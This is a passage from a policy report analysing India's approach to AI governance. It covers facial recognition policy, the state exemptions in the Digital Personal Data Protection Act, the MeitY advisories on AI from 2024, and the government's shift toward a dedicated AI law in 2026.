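The new version keeps most of the text but drops the call for a data protection law that binds the police. In its place, a single sentence says that MeitY "is involved in establishing the Data Protection Framework", an odd description eight months after Parliament had passed the DPDP Act. The new version is firmer on liability. It calls for rules on who is liable for harm from facial recognition and to what extent, and it mentions compensation for financial loss. It is also more cautious about DigiYatra's benefits,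 noting that the scheme was running at only three airports and that nobody had yet assessed in depth whether it had improved the service.

### The case for a statute and a moratorium

Singh, Kansra and colleagues (2022), a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, disagreed with NITI Aayog's starting point. Their *Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* proposed a separate law on facial recognition that would authorise each use, and a nationwide moratorium on all uses until that law was in place. They argued that the technology can do damage that is difficult to reverse, and that the state may not interfere with citizens' rights without a law that permits it.

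This argument is strong for police use, and NITI Aayog's paper practically concedes it. The paper accepts that any government use must pass the Puttaswamy test, which first requires a valid law. A police force without such a law cannot pass the test by improving its audits or setting up an ethics committee. Yet neither version of the paper recommends that police forces stop using facial recognition until such a law exists.

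The paper treats enrolment in DigiYatra as a voluntary agreement, which existing rules on sensitive personal data already cover because the DigiYatra Foundation is a company. The Puttaswamy test would apply to the scheme only if the government made it compulsory. Singh and colleagues reply that consent is not enough when people cannot know what harm may follow, and that whoever obtains consent should have a duty to ensure that no harm results. They call DigiYatra's promises of self-regulation "only a myth" without legislation behind them. The provision on sharing data with security agencies supports their argument, since a passenger who agrees to faster boarding has not obviously agreed to have their data shared in this way.

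The group wanted a second moratorium, on police use, until the systems are 100 per cent accurate. This is much less convincing. No system is likely to reach that standard, so the moratorium would in effect be a permanent ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. Accuracy is also the wrong condition, because perfectly accurate software would be even better at tracking protesters.

The 2024 version added compensation, one of the group's demands, though nothing shows that the demand prompted the change. It still divided facial recognition into security and non-security uses, which the group had called inaccurate because it hides commercial uses. The group had wanted separate categories for commercial use, public services and law enforcement.

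### Who should take part in decisions

The second part of the 2024 study on participation comes closer to the critics' view of the law. Parthasarathy, Jauhar and three colleagues wrote it; three of the five are from the Centre for Responsible AI and two, including Jauhar, are from Vidhi. They say the state must provide procedural guarantees against abuse, in addition to having a law, a legitimate aim and proportionality. The university group had accused NITI Aayog of leaving out the requirement for procedural guarantees. They also put the burden on the state to show that facial recognition works better than the methods it replaces.

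The paper's main proposal is a procedure called the "decision sieve". At each stage of a system's life, the relevant groups share information and make a decision, which then passes to the next stage. The authors choose the groups by asking who has power over the system, who has a legitimate claim, whose claim is urgent and who could suffer harm. For police facial recognition, the five groups are law enforcement (in which the authors include lawmakers), civil society, software suppliers, people awaiting trial, and the judiciary.

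Different decisions would involve different participants. Lawmakers, civil society and representatives of the affected population would consider whether the police should use facial recognition at all. Civil society, the police and the supplier would decide what data to train it on. Civil society's opinion might count for more than the supplier's on privacy, while judges and police might have more say over whether a match is valid as evidence.

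Delhi's police treated a similarity score of 80 per cent as a positive match and might still investigate someone who scored lower. Parthasarathy and colleagues call the figure arbitrary and point out that 80 per cent can mean different things in different products, since no body sets standards for them. A higher threshold would cast suspicion on fewer innocent people but miss more offenders. Setting the threshold is a political choice as much as a technical one, and there is a good case for letting people outside the police help to make it.

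The second use case is large language models, which generate text, in healthcare. The participants are doctors, patients, funders, lawyers, developers and hospital administrators. If a hospital wanted a model to write discharge summaries, patients, doctors and developers would first decide together whether this was feasible. Because medical mistakes can do serious harm, the authors would confine the models to clerical work, clinical tasks that staff can check, and advice that leaves the decision with a doctor.

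The authors acknowledge that they have not tried the procedure in a police force or a hospital, and that even a well-run system could misidentify an individual or subject everyone to surveillance. A more serious problem is that the procedure gives nobody a veto. If civil society objects, it leaves a good record of the objection but does nothing to stop the police from going ahead. The land acquisition law that the first part of the study uses as a precedent is stronger, because where the government needs families' consent, it cannot proceed without it.

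### How far this supports sector-specific rules

The strongest argument for sector-specific rules is that the same principle requires different things in different settings. Consent can provide much of the protection people need at an airport, but almost none in front of a police camera. In a courtroom, the main danger may be a judge who trusts the software too much. No single set of general duties would have produced a ban on scoring defendants for bail, or a rule about who can enrol a passenger's wife.

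Rules for particular uses don't necessarily require a separate statute for each sector. NITI Aayog warned against "piecemeal statutes emerging in silos" and wanted a whole-of-government approach, with a general data protection law as the foundation. Several safeguards, including impact assessments, independent audits and a way to complain, recur in nearly all of these documents. Parliament could put these in one law and leave the details to rules for each use. The institutional papers are at least as consistent with that arrangement as with a series of separate Acts.

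Sector-specific rules also need someone with the authority and the will to make them. The Supreme Court's committee can draft rules for judges, and the civil aviation ministry can revise its own policy. Rules for the police are harder to get, because the police answer mainly to state governments, which may like the technology as it is. In his signed work, Jauhar treats the lack of legal safeguards on police use as a fault in itself, and with Vipra he pointed to state legislation as a possible remedy. This is good evidence that he wanted binding rules for police use, but not that he wanted a separate law for every other use.

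## Binding law: the data protection act, the 2024 advisories and the proposed Digital India Act

Jauhar's concern about the police is part of a wider argument about the government's use of AI. In his 2022 column, he predicted that the government and its agencies would be the dominant user in India, citing NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy as evidence. He argued that any law would therefore have to cover the state's own systems, with checks and balances and standards for state liability. He accepted that there would be "exceptions to the rules", but warned against a law that put strict duties on companies while granting "sweeping exemptions" for predictive policing and surveillance.

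His prediction has held up less well than his argument. He wrote four months before the launch of ChatGPT, and private AI services in India probably now have far more users than any government system. But people can't opt out of dealing with the police or the office that decides on their benefits, as they can with a chatbot. Amnesty International made a similar point about India's AI summit in February 2026, saying that automation and facial recognition were helping state surveillance and harming poor and marginalised people most, according to Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026).

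The column's example of the problem was the 2019 data protection bill, whose Section 35 allowed the central government to exempt its own agencies. A parliamentary committee left the section largely unchanged, and dissenting MPs called the bill "Orwellian", as The Quint reported. Parliament never passed the bill, and the DPDP Act of August 2023 took its place.

Jauhar does not appear to have published a view on the DPDP Act, the March 2024 advisories, the Digital India Act or the measures that followed, so the comparisons below with his 2022 criteria are this report's inferences. His Financial Express opinion piece, known only from Vidhi's notice, appeared on 4 January 2024, eight weeks before the first March advisory, so it cannot be a comment on that advisory.

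### The state under the DPDP Act

India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the official text, includes the state in its definition of a "person". A ministry that decides why and how to process personal data therefore has the same basic duties as a bank. It must have a lawful purpose, keep the data secure and tell people about a breach. The Act's exceptions then remove these duties in stages.

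The state can process data without consent to carry out any function that a law gives it. It can also reuse data to decide on benefits, licences and permits if the person previously consented for another benefit or if the data is in a database that the central government has notified. The Act gives the example of a pregnant woman who signs up for maternity benefits, after which the government may use her data to check whether she qualifies for other benefits. This could help a family that did not know what it was entitled to. But the duty to give notice applies when consent is requested, so a person may not know that an office has assessed her.

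Section 17(1) removes much more for several kinds of processing, including work to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences. It keeps only two of the general obligations, which are responsibility for complying with the Act and reasonable security. The police therefore do not have to make sure that data is accurate before using it for a decision about someone, and that person has no right under the Act to have it corrected. This is a serious gap for facial recognition, because an old or mislabelled photograph in a police database can lead officers to the wrong person.

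Section 17(2)(a) lets the central government exempt a state body from the entire Act. Indian Kanoon's *Section 17(2) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) lists the permitted grounds, which include national security, friendly relations with foreign states and public order. The Act uses the Constitution's definition of the state, which includes state governments and local authorities, so the power could presumably extend to a state's police force.

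If police investigating an offence film a protest and run the footage through facial recognition software, they don't have to tell the protesters or correct a mistaken match, but they must keep the footage secure. If the central government has exempted the force, it doesn't have to secure the footage either. A protester whose face appeared in a leaked file could not then complain to the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act, because the force would not have breached the Act.

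The Indian law firm Economic Laws Practice gives the fullest criticism of this power in *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026). It points out that an exemption needs no time limit, no list of the data it covers and no safeguards, and that the government does not have to lay it before Parliament. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also lets governments restrict people's rights, but only through legislation that specifies the purpose, the categories of data, the safeguards and how long the state may keep the data. In India, the central government also appoints the Board's members and can remove them. A committee under the Cabinet Secretary, which includes MeitY's secretary, selects the chairperson.

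The remaining check is the courts, where Economic Laws Practice expects the exemption to be most vulnerable on proportionality, the last part of the test in the Puttaswamy privacy judgment. Section 17(1) shows that Parliament could excuse the state from asking for consent and still require it to keep data secure, so the government would have to explain why it needed to suspend all the duties in the act. This argument is good because the police already need no consent for their legal functions, so the wider exemption mainly removes other duties, and it is hard to see how careless storage would serve national security.

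Some secrecy is defensible, because an intelligence agency cannot notify the people it is watching, and a detailed public exemption might reveal its methods. But neither reason explains why an exemption should last indefinitely, or why no independent person should review it in private.

Section 17(2)(a) is a sweeping exemption by Jauhar's criteria. While the bill was in Parliament, the researcher Srinivas Kodali argued that it would let the government use facial recognition to build surveillance systems, according to Biometric Update's *India’s data protection bill passes lower house of Parliament, raises privacy concerns*. Jauhar also complains that companies face a strict regime while the state escapes it. This fits the Act less well, because the government can also excuse start-ups from some duties, and for five years after the Act takes effect it can exempt any company from any provision.

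The Act does little about state liability. It has no section on compensation, and penalties go to the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. If the Board fined a central ministry, the government would in effect be paying itself, and the person harmed would receive nothing from the fine.

### Public data and automated decisions

Two other gaps affect both corporate and state use of AI. The first is that the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else was legally required to publish. In the statute's example, a blogger posts her own data on social media. A developer could copy photographs she has posted of herself into a face database without breaching the Act. The exception would not cover photographs a friend posted without her involvement, but software that collects millions of images cannot easily distinguish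 the two.

The second gap concerns decisions made by software. Anyone who uses personal data to make a decision about a person must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. This duty is useful and applies whether a clerk or an algorithm decides, but a model given correct data about a family can still wrongly reject its claim if it weighs the facts badly. The Act gives people rights to see, correct or erase their data, to complain and to nominate somebody to act for them, but no right to have an automated decision explained or reviewed by a human. The EU's regulation, by contrast, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have serious effects on a person.

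### When the Act takes effect

Most of this is not yet in force. The government released draft rules under the Act in January 2025 and received 6,915 comments, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. It notified the final rules on 14 November 2025 according to the Bureau, but on 13 November according to the footnotes to the official text of the Act and Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*.

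The provisions that set up the Board took effect at once. Those on consent managers, registered services through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later, in November 2026. The main duties and rights start after eighteen months, on 13 May 2027, three years and nine months after Parliament passed the Act. DPDP Wiki's *Section 17* (2023), a reference page by a software vendor, gives the same date for the exemptions. It is therefore too early to know how often the government will exempt state bodies, and the criticism above concerns what the text permits.

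### The advisories of March 2024

MeitY moved much faster on generative AI by issuing advisories, which needed no new law. In December 2023 it sent intermediaries an advisory about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. It sent another advisory on 1 March 2024, shortly before a general election.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the March advisory required intermediaries and platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "untested" or unreliable AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". They had to warn users, perhaps with a pop-up, that the output might be wrong, and label material that could pass as misinformation or a deepfake so that people could trace its origin. They also had to prevent uses of AI that allowed discrimination or threatened the electoral process. Companies had 15 days to report what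 they had done, and the advisory mentioned possible penalties under the Information Technology Act.

Experts quickly objected that a permission requirement would stifle start-ups and that the advisory did not define its main terms. A licensing system needs a standard for granting licences, and "unreliable" can't be that standard because every language model makes mistakes. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at MeitY, tried to reassure start-ups by posting on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms. The advisory itself made no such distinction, so a start-up would have had to rely on his post for the exemption.

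On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the status reports but still required companies to label untested models as fallible. The new version also required platforms not to let people use AI to create or spread unlawful content. The Wire's *India needs a law to govern generative AI* adds that the new advisory required watermarks on deepfakes and a way to trace anyone who altered them.

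IAPP considered the revision balanced. It was easier on companies releasing a model but harsher in one respect, because it warned that users as well as platforms could face prosecution. Any prosecution would still have to rely on an existing offence, because an advisory cannot create one.

Neither version of the advisory covered the state's own use of AI. Both were addressed to intermediaries and platforms, which do not include a police force running facial recognition on its own cameras. The first version would have given the government a veto over private models without restricting its own systems. Judged by Jauhar's 2022 criteria, the advisories put the burden on companies and did not address the risks he considered most important.

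### The Digital India Act

The Digital India Act could have been a more durable basis for such duties. MeitY presented its outline to companies and other interested groups in 2023. Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, describe a plan to regulate emerging technologies, including AI and virtual reality. The plan proposed a legal and institutional framework for testing the quality of high-risk AI systems.

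This idea was promising but had too little detail to assess properly. Much would have depended on who decided which systems were high-risk, and whether that decision-maker could classify police systems as high-risk.

Mandal and Rishikaa reported in 2025 that the government had still not circulated a draft, two years after the presentation. Vidhi published an opinion on the proposal, *How the Digital India Act will shape the future* (Chauriha, 2023), but Jauhar's colleague Sanhita Chauriha wrote it, so it is not evidence of his views.

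### From guidelines to a promised AI law

MeitY published its India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, and its secretary, S. Krishnan, told the press that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*. The guidelines, which are not binding, set out seven principles and propose an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that they also recommend reviewing existing laws to find gaps, including on liability and copyright.

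On 19 December the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law covering all sectors at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the government cited the Information Technology Act and data protection law as ways to deal with many of the risks. This was optimistic, since the main duties in the DPDP Act were still seventeen months from taking effect.

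The first binding rules specifically about AI came two months later. Since 20 February 2026, amended rules under the Information Technology Act have required intermediaries to take precautions over realistic AI-generated audio and video. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by an international law firm, stresses that the rules apply only to intermediaries and are not a general AI statute. If a court or a competent authority flags AI-generated content, the platform must remove it within three hours, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). This leaves very little time to contest a bad order. The rules are much firmer law than the advisories but share their imbalance, since they bind companies and strengthen the authorities that can order removals without restricting the state's own use of AI.

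The government then changed its mind about an AI statute. On 11 June 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, said India needed a new law specifically for AI because the world had changed so much since the Information Technology Act of 2000. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* observed that this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, covering safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm. Two weeks later, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026), he said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for legislation and that the paper would come in the "coming weeks".

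The consultation paper has not appeared. On 6 December, about four weeks after the original deadline, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to progress in advanced models. That is a fair reason to revise a chapter on frontier systems, but a weak one for delaying rules on police cameras or welfare algorithms, whose problems have been known for years.

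Vaishnaw's remarks give little sign that the law will cover the state. He said in October that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. His comments on the government's own use of AI, as The New Indian Express reports them, are about procurement. He said departments would invite bids from a list of approved firms. Approving suppliers in advance may improve quality, but it doesn't settle who is liable when a department's system harms someone.

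### The case for a light touch and the case against

Supporters of light regulation have a good argument about companies. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and a new statute might only duplicate the old offence. In Trilegal's *Regulation of AI in India* (2025), Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm, argues that existing laws already address many of the risks and that enforcement needs to be stronger. The first March advisory is perhaps the best evidence for this view. Officials responded to a real problem with a rule that nobody could apply, and had to withdraw it within two weeks. If Parliament had put the same requirement in a statute, removing it would have taken much longer.

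The usual objection to waiting is that delay causes harm. Sinha (2024), in *The Five Pillars of AI Governance in India*, points to social media, which grew without oversight until misinformation and privacy problems were entrenched, and to the financial innovation that led to the 2008 crisis. He concludes that governments should make rules before the risks mature. The social media example is stronger, because banks already had many rules before 2008, and the crisis shows the danger of bad regulation as much as of late regulation.

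A better argument against relying on existing law is that it usually depends on somebody noticing the harm and complaining. A family that loses a benefit because of a model's error may never learn that a model was involved, and the DPDP Act will not entitle the family to an explanation. Requirements to test a system and disclose its use before deployment would protect people who are in no position to sue.

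The case for light-touch regulation assumes that existing law applies and that the authorities only need to enforce it. This case is weakest where the state uses AI, because stricter enforcement of the DPDP Act would not affect a police database that the central government had exempted from it.
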